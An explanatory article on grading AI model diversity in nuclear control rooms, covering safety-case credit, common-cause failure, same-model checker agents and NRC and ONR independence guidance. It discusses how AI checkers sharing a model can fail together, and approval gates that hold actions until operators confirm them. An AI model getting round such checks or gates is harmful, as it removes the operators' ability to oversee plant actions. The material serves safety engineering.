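# Grading AI model diversity by safety-case credit and the consequence of correlated failure

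## Credited functions, safety barriers and common-cause failure

Model diversity means running AI functions on different underlying models, so that a defect in one model is less likely to make all the functions fail at once. The question of when to require it arises in plants that use several AI tools and rely on one to catch what another misses. Nuclear and aviation engineers faced the same question about pumps, relays and flight computers long before language models existed, and most of the terms come from those fields.

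### What it means to credit a function

A British nuclear site licence requires its holder to produce a safety case, which is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), expects the argument to connect claims to evidence through reasoning. ONR's *Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors, gives the sample claim that the fuel keeps its integrity, and so holds back fission products, in normal operation and in the faults that designers anticipate. Evidence for this claim would include calculations, test results and operating experience. The plant's safety also depends on the operator carrying out what the argument assumes, such as operating limits, maintenance and training.

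A safety case credits a function when its argument relies on that function succeeding. Without the function, the argument would no longer reach its conclusion. Regulators use the same term. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides its reviewers of digital control systems, makes one group of reviewers responsible for checking that the equipment "performs the functions credited in the safety analysis".

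Suppose, for example, that the pressure in a vessel rises to a dangerous level about once in a hundred years, and that the relief valve fails to open on one such occasion in a thousand. The one-in-a-thousand figure is the valve's probability of failure on demand, the chance that a protective function fails when it is needed. The vessel then bursts about once in a hundred thousand years. If the acceptable limit is once in ten thousand years, the safety argument succeeds with the valve and fails without it, so opening the valve is a credited function. Operators may also find it useful to have a control-room screen that plots the same pressure, but the calculation does not depend on it. The screen would earn credit only if the once-in-a-hundred-years figure relied on operators watching it and stepping in early.

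Whether a measure is credited depends on the argument in the safety case, so two plants could install the same screen and only one of them credit it. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft out for consultation, allows an operator to make safety claims on measures it installed for other purposes, provided the claims are appropriate.

"Important to safety" and "safety-related" are looser terms, and they cause confusion because regulators use them differently. In the United States, "safety-related" equipment is a strict class within the wider group that is "important to safety". A petitioner asked the NRC in 2015 to define the wider term. The agency declined, but agreed in its response to public comments that some control and display systems outside the strict class can still matter for safe operation. Gary Johnson, the commenter who raised this point, had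 studied accidents with significant core damage and found that many of the control and display systems that contributed to them were not safety systems.

The British draft draws the distinction almost the other way round. It uses "safety system" for one that responds to a fault, and "safety-related system" for one that does an ordinary operational job that also benefits safety. ONR's examples of the latter are indications that might inform an operator's actions and communications systems that carry information during an accident. A vendor's assurance that an AI tool "is not safety-related" could therefore mean opposite things in Britain and the United States, and it doesn't establish in either country whether anyone's safety argument depends on the tool.

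### Barriers, and ways of multiplying them

A safety barrier is equipment, or a human action, that stops a fault from becoming harm or limits the harm. The relief valve is one, and so is an operator who shuts down a reactor by hand. Defence in depth means arranging barriers in series, so that each makes up for the failure of the one before. The British draft follows the international scheme of five levels:

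1. sound design and construction, which prevent faults;
2. controls and alarms, which detect abnormal operation and stop it from escalating;
3. safety measures that control the faults for which the designers planned;
4. measures for severe accidents beyond those plans;
5. emergency response on and off the site, which limits the harm from a release.

ONR wants these levels to be independent where possible, meaning that the failure of one does not make the failure of another more likely. Without independence, the number of levels overstates the protection they provide, because three levels that share a power supply can all fail in the same power cut. ONR's *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023) cites the 2011 Fukushima accident, where one event disrupted safety systems across the whole site despite the differences and distances between them.

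Within a level, engineers can also provide more than one means of performing a function, which is called redundancy whether or not the means are alike. Diversity is performing or checking a function by means that differ in design, so that one defect is less likely to defeat them all. Two identical pumps give redundancy without diversity. A centrifugal pump and a pump that works on another principle give both, but they are not independent if the same electrical cable feeds them. Engineers often add segregation, which is physical separation by distance or a barrier such as a fire wall.

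ONR recommends redundancy against random failures, and diversity and segregation against common-cause failure, in which two or more components or functions fail from one shared cause. The shared cause may be a service such as cooling water, a location, a principle of operation, or a human mistake in design or maintenance. For software and AI, design mistakes are the main concern.

### Two identical channels

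Suppose a reactor has a protection channel made up of a temperature sensor, a small computer and a relay. When the temperature passes a limit, the channel shuts the reactor down. The owner adds a second, identical channel, and either one can shut the reactor down on its own.

Suppose random faults, such as a broken wire or a worn relay, disable each channel on one demand in a hundred. If these faults occur independently, both channels fail on only one demand in ten thousand (0.01 × 0.01), so adding a second, identical channel cuts this kind of failure a hundredfold.

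Now suppose that the program in both computers contains a mistake that shows itself on one demand in a thousand, perhaps when the temperature climbs faster than the programmer expected. Both computers run the same program on nearly the same readings, and both miss the limit. Write *p* for the chance that random faults disable one channel and *c* for the chance that a demand triggers the shared mistake. The chance that the pair fails is

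*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*²

which comes to about 0.0011, eleven times the figure for random faults alone. Almost all of it is the shared mistake. A third identical channel lowers the total to about 0.0010, and no number of further copies will bring it below 0.001.

Regulators account for this floor when they assess reliability claims. ONR limits the reliability an operator may claim for any single system, however much duplication it contains. The limit is typically between one failure in a thousand demands and one in a hundred thousand. An operator who needs higher reliability than this should consider adding a second system of a different kind.

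Redundant mechanical parts are partly protected from common-cause failure because they wear out at different times, but copies of a program do not wear. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) states that identical software with identical inputs offers no protection against a common-mode software fault. One of its examples is the Ariane 5 rocket, which carried two inertial reference units, one as backup, with the same hardware and software. A number grew too large for the program, and the active unit shut down, as designed. The backup had shut down moments earlier for the same reason, and the launcher was lost. Another example is an Airbus A330 whose three primary flight-control computers failed almost together as it touched down in Taipei in June 2020. The failure disabled the ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The crew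 braked manually and stopped about 30 feet short of the end of the runway.

The software behind the A330 failure had supported more than 8.7 million flight cycles without another report of the problem. A long clean record is good evidence against frequent faults but much weaker evidence against a rare fault present in every copy. The NRC says that nobody can fully test a digital system unless its design is fairly simple, and that a hidden defect can survive verification until an unusual plant condition triggers it.

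Replacing one of the two programs with another team's work would probably remove the mistake about fast temperature rises, since two teams are unlikely to make identical errors. It would not help if both teams worked from the same specification and that specification gave the wrong limit. Ashmore and colleagues point out that connecting the channels to different sensors helps less than it might seem to, because working sensors all sample much the same situation. Diversity lowers *c* but seldom brings it to zero.

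### Two agents on one model

Most current AI tools for reading and writing text rest on a foundation model, a large model that a developer trains once on very broad data and others adapt to many tasks. An agent is such a model with a role, instructions and perhaps access to databases or other software. A plant can set up one agent to propose and another to criticise, but if both run on the same foundation model, they are closer to the two identical channels than to two colleagues.

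*Common Cause Failure*, a wiki entry on systems of several language-model agents, identifies the shared base model as their main common cause of failure. Agents on one model have the same knowledge gaps, reasoning biases and miscalibration (a mismatch between expressed confidence and accuracy). The entry contains no measurements, but the mechanism is hard to dispute. If the training data held little about an unusual valve arrangement, an agent that recommends an action on that valve and an agent that reviews the recommendation both lack the same knowledge. If the model tends to sound certain on such topics, the reviewer may well approve with the same misplaced certainty.

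The comparison with protection channels is inexact because language models usually generate text with some randomness, so one model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. A second run can therefore reveal a random error in the first, much as a duplicate relay covers for a broken one. But a second run is a poor defence against errors caused by something the model never learned or learned wrongly.

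Developers can also separate agents without changing the model. They can keep each agent's working text apart, so that a false statement in one conversation does not reach another. *Common Cause Failure* treats this as the counterpart of physical separation and considers it enforceable. Developers can also give the agents different instructions, telling one to assist and another to find fault. *Common Cause Failure* is more doubtful about this, because a new role on the same model does not necessarily produce a function that fails independently. Using a different foundation model separates the agents further, but developers draw on many of the same sources of text, so how far the models' errors coincide has to be measured.

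### Four functions in a control room

*Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications* (Hildebrandt, 2026) describes a design for a "workroom" of AI agents that would run beside a nuclear plant's control room. One agent follows the alarms, another retrieves procedures, and another challenges unsupported claims and out-of-date readings. The agents can query plant data but cannot operate the plant, and authority stays with the licensed staff.

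A hypothetical control room, similar to that design but simpler, uses language models for four functions, none of which can move a valve or start a pump.

| Function | What it does | Who acts on its output |
|---|---|---|
| Shift-log formatter | Puts the operators' typed notes into the standard layout of the shift log, with times, equipment names and headings in their places | The next crew reads the log at handover, and engineers may consult it later |
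| Alarm summariser | Condenses a burst of alarms into a short account of which came first, which are still active and which have changed | Operators use it to decide where to look first; the full alarm list remains on its usual display |
| Procedure adviser | Compares plant readings with the conditions for entering each written procedure and suggests which procedure applies | The shift supervisor chooses the procedure, and operators carry it out |
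| Action checker | Compares an action that an operator proposes, such as closing a particular valve, with the procedure and the state of the plant, and either raises an objection or raises none | The operator goes ahead, or stops and consults the supervisor |

Suppose coolant is leaking from one system, and the model behind the procedure adviser confuses that system with a similar one next to it and suggests the wrong procedure. The supervisor, who is busy and has no obvious reason to doubt the suggestion, accepts it, and an operator proposes the first step, closing a valve. If the action checker runs on the same model, it may confuse the two systems in the same way and fail to flag the step. The operator could reasonably take the agreement between the two outputs as confirmation, although the second adds little independent evidence. A checker running on a different model might have caught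 the error.

An agent works from a snapshot of the plant taken when it starts to compose an answer. Hildebrandt warns that a response can be well reasoned for that snapshot and unsafe by the time somebody reads it. If the adviser and the checker both rely on the same outdated reading, they can both be wrong even if they run on different models.

The owner of this control room could run all four functions on one model, which is cheap and leaves a single product to test and maintain. Buying four models would mean four sets of tests, updates and suppliers. Neither choice is obviously right. Under one proposed rule, whether a function must run on a different model from the others depends on whether the safety case credits it and how much harm its errors could do.

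## The rule that ties model diversity to credit and consequence

Hildebrandt (2026), in *Nuclear AI Wiki*, proposes a rule for deciding when AI functions in a nuclear plant need different models. The wiki condenses six reports by Hildebrandt, who works at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, and includes the entry *Common Cause Failure*. The rule is a researcher's proposal, not a regulation. The nine control-room scenarios in the wiki's *Report 4* are conceptual designs. *Report 3* lists eight gaps in the NRC's framework, including the lack of any process for assessing model heterogeneity.

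The rule itself appears in Nuclear AI Wiki's *Model Heterogeneity* and has three tiers:

1. Credited functions must have full model diversity, because the risk of a common-cause failure in a shared model is unacceptable.
2. Advisory functions, where an operator makes the final decision, need diversity in proportion to the consequences of an error.
3. Utility functions, such as formatting, can use a single model, because efficiency outweighs the benefit of diversity.

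Full model diversity, or full model heterogeneity, means that functions that back up or check each other run on different foundation models. Copies of one model do not qualify, and neither do versions of it fine-tuned for particular jobs. The requirement applies to pairs of functions, so a formatter and a procedure adviser can share a model if neither backs up or checks the other.

### The argument for the rule

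Suppose the procedure adviser's mistakes lead operators to propose a wrong action on one occasion in a thousand. The action checker reviews every proposal and, according to the safety case, catches nine wrong actions in ten. If that is correct, a wrong action gets through on one occasion in ten thousand.

The claim depends on how well the checker catches this particular adviser's mistakes. A checker might catch nine in ten of the wrong actions that engineers write for a test, but far fewer of those that come from a model like its own. If it shares all of the adviser's misunderstandings, wrong actions get through on one occasion in a thousand, the same rate as with no checker. Crediting the checker in the safety case therefore means assuming that it is largely independent of the adviser, even if nobody wrote that assumption down.

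Nuclear AI Wiki's *Epistemic Independence* is at the pessimistic end of this range, giving a same-model check no additional safety margin. That is probably too strong, since a second run can catch random errors. But an owner who does not know how often the adviser and the checker err together cannot defend the figure of nine in ten either.

There are cheaper ways to make two agents differ than buying a second model. Hildebrandt rejects four of them in Nuclear AI Wiki's *Monoculture Collapse*:

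- Different random seeds vary the output, but the model's systematic biases stay the same.
- Asking an agent to write out its reasoning step by step does not change the model that does the reasoning.
- Different reference documents give the agents different facts, which the same model then interprets with the same biases.
- Fine-tuned variants keep the biases that their common base model acquired in its original training.

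Advisory functions get more lenient treatment because a person stands between the AI's output and the plant. Operators have their own training, as well as instruments and written procedures that do not depend on the model, so Hildebrandt regards the operator as the true independent check. He wants the system's design to protect this role. Nuclear AI Wiki's *Human Authority* describes a gate that blocks a safety-significant action until the operator confirms it through a separate input channel. The AI cannot produce that confirmation. Instructing the AI to ask for permission would be weaker, since a model may not follow its instructions in unusual circumstances.

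The gate ensures that an operator approved the action, but the operator may have approved it only because the AI suggested it. *Report 3* therefore recommends that operators form their own assessment before they consult the AI. Operators who read the AI's suggestion first are a less independent check than the rule assumes.

A second model mostly adds cost where no safety decision depends on the output. Hildebrandt estimates that using several models roughly doubles a system's complexity, though he does not explain how he measured complexity. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) warns that diversity in digital control systems increases errors as well as complexity. Requiring different models everywhere could therefore make a plant less safe, so it makes sense to reserve the requirement for functions where a shared error matters.

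### How diversity can be partial

A proportional requirement makes sense only if diversity comes in degrees. *Epistemic Independence* lists five dimensions on which two agents can be more or less independent. For the adviser and the checker, they would work as follows:

- *Context.* Each agent has its own context window, the text that a model can draw on when it answers.
- *Model.* The agents run on different foundation models.
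- *History.* The agents have had different conversations. An adviser that has discussed one explanation of a leak for an hour may have settled on it, while a checker that starts afresh has not.
- *Time.* The agents reason at different moments. A checker that queries the plant a minute later may find that a reading has changed.
- *Information.* The agents receive different subsets of the available information, such as readings from different sensors.

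Only the model dimension requires a second foundation model. For advisory functions, Hildebrandt accepts agents that share a model but have different instructions, retrieved documents and conversation histories, on the grounds that these differences provide some independence.

This seems to conflict with *Monoculture Collapse*, where he says that different documents do not solve the problem of a shared model. The two entries are easier to reconcile if they concern different errors. If the adviser makes a mistake because it retrieved an out-of-date procedure, a checker that uses the same model but has the current version can catch it. But if the model confuses two neighbouring cooling systems regardless of what it reads, new documents will not help. Separating the agents' contexts, histories and information protects against errors that enter through the conversation or the documents, but not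 against errors that come from training.

Separating information may also take more work than it appears. Nuclear AI Wiki's *Report 2* surveys twelve software frameworks for building multi-agent systems and finds none that enforces differences in what the agents can see. A plant that wanted this separation would probably have to build it itself.

Nuclear AI Wiki's *Scenario 4* illustrates the kind of safety check Hildebrandt has in mind. One agent studies the plant data and recommends a safety-significant action. A second agent, running on a different provider's model, independently assesses the same data without seeing the recommendation. A separate program checks both conclusions against a knowledge graph (a structured store of facts) containing the plant's operating limits and the conditions for using each procedure. If a statement conflicts with the graph, the program blocks it before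 the operator sees it. If the agents disagree, the operator sees both assessments, and the plant takes the conservative course until the operator resolves the matter.

Withholding the recommendation matters because a reviewer that has read a plausible answer may go along with it. But the two agents share their plant data, so even Hildebrandt's example of full model diversity is only partly independent on the information dimension.

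### The four control-room functions under the rule

The shift-log formatter is a utility function. It can run on any model the owner already has, including the one behind the procedure adviser.

The procedure adviser is an advisory function because the shift supervisor chooses the procedure. The consequences of its errors depend on the state of the plant. During normal operation, a wrong suggestion may waste a few minutes, but during a coolant leak it could send the crew into the wrong procedure. An owner can't realistically install a second model once a leak begins, so the system has to be designed for a leak from the start.

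Nuclear AI Wiki's *Scenario 9* describes such a case. An earthquake coincides with a coolant leak, and the readings resemble those of a familiar accident with a different cause. The operator makes the final decision, but Hildebrandt still uses different models so that the agents do not all give the same wrong answer. His claim that diversity ensures this is too strong, because he describes the event as outside every model's training data, and different models can still make the same error in a situation they were not trained on.

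The action checker is advisory in form, since the operator may overrule its objection. If the safety case includes a claim that it catches nine wrong actions in ten, it is also a credited function and needs a different model from the adviser. *Epistemic Independence* would require this anyway, because it calls for full heterogeneity for any function that checks whether an action is safe. A function can be both advisory and credited, because "advisory" refers to who makes the decision and "credited" to what is assumed in the safety argument. Where both apply, the stricter requirement should prevail. Otherwise, an owner could claim the checker's benefit in the safety case and avoid the corresponding duty by pointing out that the operator makes the decision.

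So far, two models are enough: one for the checker and another for the formatter and the adviser. The alarm summariser is harder to assign.

### Where the rule is unclear

*Model Heterogeneity* lists summarisation and formatting as utility functions. This is reasonable for a summary of a training course but much less so for a summary of alarms. Nuclear AI Wiki's *Alarm Prioritization* explains that dozens or hundreds of alarms can go off within seconds of a disturbance. Operators have to distinguish the alarm that marks the original event from those that naturally follow, those that point to a further failure, and those unrelated to the disturbance. A summary of which alarms came first and which are still active does part of this sorting for them. If it leaves out the one unexpected alarm, the operators may look in the wrong place.

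Other work by Hildebrandt also counts against the utility label. In his design for an AI workroom, he calls summarisation "a source of risk", because a summary can remove disagreement that later matters. Nuclear AI Wiki's *HSI Architecture*, on the design of control-room displays, makes an agent's summaries the main link between the AI agents and the operator. Summarisation in that role clearly informs safety decisions, though how heavily operators come to rely on the summaries is an empirical question.

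*AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) offers a better way to classify such tools, based on who uses the output and for what. Bye, who works at the same institute, places AI alarm filtering inside the control loop, which includes the operators and the functions that directly influence the plant in real time. He also describes how a tool's category can change. Engineers already use language models to search reports of past events, at their desks and with time to think, and this raises little regulatory concern for him. If the plant connects the same search tool to a system that advises operators during an event, he would treat it like any other advisory system in the control room.

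The alarm summariser is an advisory function by Bye's test, and the owner has to decide which model it should run on. If it shares a model with the adviser, both may misread the same alarm, and their agreement could look like confirmation. If it shares a model with the checker, a misleading summary may prompt an action that the checker then fails to catch. A third model would reduce both risks but cost more. The example keeps the full alarm list on its usual display, which gives operators a check without AI if they have time to read it.

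It is also unclear which functions count as "credited". *Model Heterogeneity* explains safety-credited functions as those where the AI's assessment "directly informs safety decisions". A procedure adviser does that during a leak, so it would belong to the top tier, even though it is clearly an advisory function. *Report 3* assumes that AI is only advisory and neither operates safety equipment nor feeds data into the logic that does. Under that assumption, the top tier would be empty if it excluded every function where a human makes the decision, but including every function that informs a safety decision would remove the most important functions from the middle tier.

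The narrower meaning of credit avoids this difficulty by placing a function in the top tier when the safety case needs it to succeed, whoever makes the final decision. *Common Cause Failure* advises owners not to credit redundancy among AI agents for now. An owner who followed that advice would have little or nothing in the top tier, so most practical decisions would fall in the middle tier, the least precise part of the rule.

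Hildebrandt also has a second three-tier scheme, and it gives a different answer for advisory functions. Nuclear AI Wiki's *Graded Autonomy Tiers* sorts AI tools by how actively they advise and by the state of the plant:

| Autonomy tier | What the AI does | What the scheme adds at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Passive display | Shows formatted data, trends and summaries of plant readings, without recommendations | Review of the display design, and screening to see whether the change needs the NRC's prior approval |
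| 2. Active advice in normal operation | Suggests actions and sets priorities | Different models for advisory agents, and an analysis of how the AI affects human error |
| 3. Active advice in abnormal conditions and emergencies | Does the same during a disturbance or accident | An analysis demonstrating that the agents' errors are independent, mandatory approval gates, and training that keeps up operators' skills |

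The rule matches these tiers only loosely, although *Model Heterogeneity* presents it as matching them. The autonomy scheme requires different models as soon as the AI gives active advice, even in normal operation. Under the rule, an advisory function with minor consequences would presumably need very little diversity, and *Epistemic Independence* expressly allows advisory agents to share a model. For example, an owner whose tool suggests the order of routine inspections would need a second model under the autonomy scheme but probably not under the rule.

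The demand for an independence analysis in emergencies is also difficult to meet. *Model Heterogeneity* concedes that nobody can yet rigorously quantify how independent two models are, so the analysis would have to rely on qualitative arguments or on tests of particular models on particular tasks.

Finally, "proportional to consequence" has no scale. Hildebrandt does not say how serious an error must be before separate instructions are no longer enough and a second model is needed. Engineers of conventional protection systems have more guidance, because the NRC has published research on which combinations of design differences adequately reduce the risk of common-cause failure. The NRC treats whether a system needs diversity at all as a separate question. For advisory AI, the rule addresses the need for diversity in general terms but does not specify how much is enough.

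An owner could set a rough scale by comparing the harm a second model prevents with its cost. In the earlier example, operators propose a wrong action once in a thousand occasions, or ten times in ten thousand. Suppose, using invented figures, that a checker on the adviser's model misses six of those ten and a checker on a different model misses three. The second model then prevents three wrong actions in ten thousand occasions. If each wrong action wastes fifteen minutes, the second model saves forty-five minutes, which would hardly justify paying for another supplier and another round of testing. If a wrong action could drain a cooling system during a leak, preventing those three is worth a great deal. The calculation is no more reliable than the evidence on how often the models err together.

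### Two questions in place of three tiers

Much of this confusion arises because the tier names mix different properties. "Credited" describes a function's place in the safety argument, "advisory" describes who decides, and "utility" describes a kind of task. The reasoning behind the rule depends only on whether the safety case credits the function and what happens if the function and its check fail together.

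The check may be another AI function, a conventional program or a person. For the procedure adviser, it is first of all the shift supervisor. Each question has two broad answers, which gives four cases:

| | Joint failure has minor consequences | Joint failure has severe consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **The safety case credits the function** | The rule still requires full model heterogeneity. Example: a checker credited with preventing small, contained spills | Full model heterogeneity. Example: a checker credited with stopping wrong valve actions during a leak |
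| **The safety case does not credit the function** | A single model is enough. Example: the shift-log formatter | The rule requires more diversity but does not say how much. Example: the procedure adviser during a leak |

Hildebrandt introduces the rule by saying that diversity should be proportional to consequences, yet he requires full diversity for every credited function, even one whose failure would have minor consequences. An owner who credits a checker with preventing small spills would need a second model for it. A more consistent rule would relax the requirement in such cases, as long as the safety case also claimed less for the checker.

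An uncredited function can have severe consequences if it keeps running but gives a wrong answer, because that answer can mislead the people on whom the safety case does rely. The safety case still holds if the function merely stops working. When the procedure adviser goes blank, for example, the crew chooses a procedure from the instruments, as the safety case always assumed.

Suppose the safety case assumes that crews choose the wrong procedure in one leak in a thousand. The owner installs an adviser that suggests the wrong procedure in one leak in a hundred, and crews follow three in ten of its wrong suggestions. The adviser then causes wrong choices in three leaks in a thousand (0.01 × 0.3). It may also prevent some of the mistakes crews would have made without it, but cannot prevent more than the original one in a thousand. The plant is therefore less safe than its safety case claims,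 although the safety case never mentions the adviser. The analysis of human error that Hildebrandt requires for active advice could reveal this, if the analysts had realistic figures for how often crews follow bad suggestions.

A second model would help here if it contradicted the adviser often enough and early enough for the crew to reconsider. Another option is to combine a language model with a conventional rule-based program, as Nuclear AI Wiki's *Defense in Depth* recommends. The program can follow a procedure's logic and check readings against limits. It handles ambiguous situations poorly, but it does not invent facts and shares no training data with the adviser. If the entry conditions for each procedure are clear and the readings are sound, it may be a more independent check on the adviser than another language model. The rule compares only one model with several, so an owner who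 applied it literally might buy a second model where a simpler program would help more.

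## How regulators and standards already grade independence

Nuclear regulators have given owners of conventional digital systems detailed advice on when a second, different system is worth its cost. The advice follows a graded approach, in which requirements become stricter as the safety significance of a function rises. It is the closest precedent for tying model diversity to safety-case credit and the consequence of correlated failure. But regulators wrote most of it for conventional equipment and software, and none of it requires an owner to run different AI models.

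The most detailed example is the NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), usually known as Branch Technical Position 7-19. It covers common-cause failures from hidden design defects in digital instrumentation and control systems. Compliance is voluntary, but applicants who use other methods must explain how those methods meet the regulations.

The concern is older than digital control. In early 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, asked reactor manufacturers to look for failures that could disable redundant equipment all at once. It issued general design criteria in 1971, and the current version requires every reactor to have two independent systems for controlling the nuclear reaction, built on different design principles. For the protection system, which detects dangerous conditions and responds to them, the criteria require diversity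 only "to the extent practical", which leaves room for judgement.

### Three categories of safety significance

The NRC sorts digital systems into three categories, based partly on whether a system is "safety-related", the strict American class, and partly on whether it performs a safety-significant function. A function is safety-significant if losing it could seriously weaken the plant's defence in depth, reduce its safety margins or increase its risk. A system normally belongs in a category if it has at least one of that category's listed characteristics.

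| Category | Systems | Characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| High | Safety-related, with a safety-significant function | The plant's safety analysis report credits the system with a function that contributes significantly to safety; or the plant relies on it for essential control actions in an accident; or its failure could lead directly to unacceptable accident conditions if no other automatic system or tested operator action can take over |
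| Lower | Safety-related without a safety-significant function, or the reverse | The system supports a safety function indirectly; or contributes significantly to safety from outside the safety-related class; or can directly change the reactor's power, so that its failure could start an accident or damage a barrier; or is credited with meeting a diversity requirement |
| Lowest | Neither safety-related nor safety-significant | The system contributes little to safety; or has no direct effect on the reactor's power or on the barriers that contain radioactive material |

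The reactor trip system and the control-room chiller both belong to the safety-related class, but the NRC expects a less rigorous analysis of common-cause failure for the chiller because harm would follow more slowly and there are other ways to prevent it. The trip system shuts the reactor down, sometimes within moments of a fault. The chiller keeps the control room cool enough for people and equipment to work. If it fails, the staff have procedures and other ways to control the temperature, and they can shut the plant down if these do not work.

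Credit is one of several criteria, and it appears in two categories. A system credited in the safety analysis report with a major safety function belongs in the high category. A backup credited only with providing diversity has a characteristic of the lower category. A system can also reach the high category without credit if its failure could lead directly to an accident.

The NRC's categories therefore support relaxing Hildebrandt's rule for credited functions whose failure would have minor consequences, and giving some attention to functions that nobody credits.

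The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the American nuclear industry's trade association, wanted a narrower scheme. It expected only reactor trip systems and the systems that start emergency equipment to count as high-significance. It also asked NRC to leave low-significance systems, and those outside the safety-related class, out of the guidance. According to NRC's *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan*, the staff refused because the Commission's policy covers digital instrumentation and control in general, and a change to a low-significance system can still need a licence amendment. By the same logic, an AI tool that formed part of such a system would not be exempt from review merely because it was outside the safety-related class.

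The industry made its request because it doubted the value of diversity. NEI's *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2023) argues that independent, diverse systems address only some sources of common-cause failure, while adding complexity and diverting resources from more important safety work. NEI still accepts diversity where an engineering analysis supports it. Both NEI and the NRC therefore accepted that some systems deserve more protection than others, and their dispute was mostly about which ones.

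### What each category requires

Every high-category system needs a detailed defence-in-depth and diversity assessment. This is an analysis of whether the plant stays protected if a common-cause failure defeats a digital system. The applicant first looks for ways in which one defect could disable several parts of the system or make them act when they should not. For each one, the applicant has four broad options:

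- rule the failure out, for instance through diversity inside the system or, if the design is simple enough, through exhaustive testing;
- provide a different means of protection in case it happens;
- demonstrate that the plant could tolerate the consequences;
- demonstrate that it adds little to the plant's risk, or apply other measures in proportion to that risk.

The limits on tolerable consequences are stricter for more common events. If a common-cause failure coincides with a disturbance that the operator expects during the plant's life, the resulting release may not exceed 10 percent of the dose guideline. For rarer accidents, the limit is the full guideline value.

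When an applicant relies on diversity inside the system, the NRC expects each diverse part to be able to perform the safety function by itself. The parts must not share a power supply, memory or communications module whose failure could defeat the function, or engineering and maintenance tools whose failure could affect them all. If the same standard applied to AI, two foundation models from different developers would not be enough on their own, because an owner who reached both through one gateway, or configured both with one faulty tool, could still lose both together.

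For systems in the lower category, a qualitative assessment may be enough. The applicant considers the design's features, the quality of the design process and operating experience, and supports these with a failure analysis. The aim is to show that a common-cause failure is much less likely than the failures the safety analysis report already covers. Good operating experience can sometimes make up for uncertainty about the other two factors.

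This lighter assessment would be hard to carry out for a language model. The plant's owner usually knows little about how the developer trained it, and so can't easily judge the quality of the design process. Operating experience may also become outdated. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, warns that earlier evidence of good performance can quickly become obsolete when an AI system changes. A plant that updates its model every few months would keep losing part of its evidence.

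The owner of a lowest-category system can skip the detailed assessment, but only if the system meets all four of the NRC's conditions:

1. It has the characteristics of the lowest category, or documented risk information shows that it is about as insignificant as systems that do.
2. It is not interconnected with a more safety-significant system.
3. The application analyses what would happen if the system failed, including if it acted when it should not.
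4. The failure would not harm a safety function or put the plant in a condition that it could not reasonably mitigate.

The exemption therefore rests on an analysis of the particular system. Hildebrandt's rule instead exempts formatting as a type of task, which is quicker but less reliable. If the shift-log formatter stops working, the next crew sees a blank page and asks the last crew what happened. But if it turns "valve 12 closed" into "valve 21 closed", the log still looks normal. The formatter meets the fourth condition only if a crew misled in this way would find out in time, for example because operators always check a valve's position on the panel before they rely on it. To know this, an owner would have to look at how the crew uses the log.

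### A shared model as an interconnection

The second condition bears most directly on AI, because one foundation model can serve many functions. When digital systems are interconnected, the NRC applies the assessment appropriate to the most significant of them. For example, if the signal that trips the reactor can reach the final device only through ordinary control equipment, all the equipment on that path belongs in the highest category, even if its other functions are routine.

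Interconnection includes shared resources as well as cables and data links. Digital systems may share networks, controllers, power supplies or display stations, and functions that used to run on separate equipment may run on one machine. The NRC notes that a system can be risk significant because of the combined effect of its functions, even if none of them is significant alone.

To analyse this, reviewers can represent a system as "blocks". A block is a piece of equipment or software, such as a computer, a local network or a software routine, whose internal failures can credibly be assumed to stay inside it. If several functions use the same block, a failure inside it can disable all of them. The guidance does not discuss foundation models, but a model that serves four control-room functions fits this description well.

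The condition's effect on the formatter depends on how the owner shares the model. If the formatter and the action checker use the same installation on one server, a long queue of log entries at shift handover could delay the checker just as an operator proposes an action. The formatter would then be interconnected with a more significant function and would lose its exemption. It would also lose the exemption if the procedure adviser read the formatted log as background for its suggestions, because a formatting error could change the advice.

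Now suppose the owner installs separate copies of the model on separate servers, with no data passing between the functions. The copies contain the same defects, but this matters little because neither function backs up or checks the other.

The NRC's approach therefore supports Hildebrandt's view that routine functions can use the same model as important ones, but it also requires the owner to keep the routine functions from interfering with the important ones, a condition his rule leaves out. Separate installations of the same model cost more than a shared server, but probably less than buying, testing and updating another model.

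### When a diverse means becomes mandatory

The categories determine how thoroughly an applicant analyses a system. A separate policy determines when the applicant must provide a diverse means of protection. The Commission, the body of appointed members that heads the NRC, approved the current version in May 2023. Its staff had asked for more freedom to use risk calculations, including the option of leaving out a diverse automatic system where the risk did not justify one. The policy has four points:

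1. The applicant assesses the defence in depth and diversity of the plant with the new digital system in it, at a depth that matches the system's risk significance.
2. The applicant analyses each possible common-cause failure with realistic assumptions, a risk-informed approach or both.
3. The applicant demonstrates that each failure can be reasonably prevented or mitigated, or that it is not risk significant. Measures other than diversity are acceptable if the applicant demonstrates that they are adequate, and the demonstration must be stronger where the risk is greater.
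4. The main control room has displays and manual controls that are independent of the new system and diverse from it, so that operators can monitor the most important safety functions and start them by hand. An applicant may propose another approach if the plant's design is equally safe.

The third point requires a diverse means only if the failure is risk significant and the applicant has not demonstrated that other measures are adequate. The fourth point does not depend on that test, so even under this flexible policy, operators normally have a way to monitor and control essential functions without relying on the new digital system.

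The NRC also accepts several kinds of diverse means. They can perform the same function as the failed system or a different one that provides the needed protection. They can be automatic or manual, and they need not be classed as safety-related if they are good enough for the job and unlikely to suffer the same failure. For the procedure adviser, candidates might include a second foundation model, a rule-based program, a conventional display or a trained supervisor.

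People count as a diverse means only if a human factors evaluation, which studies how people perform with the equipment and time available, shows that their action is feasible and reliable. The displays and controls they need must also be unlikely to fail from the same cause as the digital system. A supervisor who learns about the plant mainly from an AI model's summary and then judges a suggestion from the same model would not meet the second condition.

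### Measuring risk without a failure rate

NRC staff say that no figure is available for how often digital common-cause failures happen, although a risk-based grading scheme might seem to need one. Their position, repeated in the NRC's reply to the industry, is that experience is still too limited to quantify the probability with confidence.

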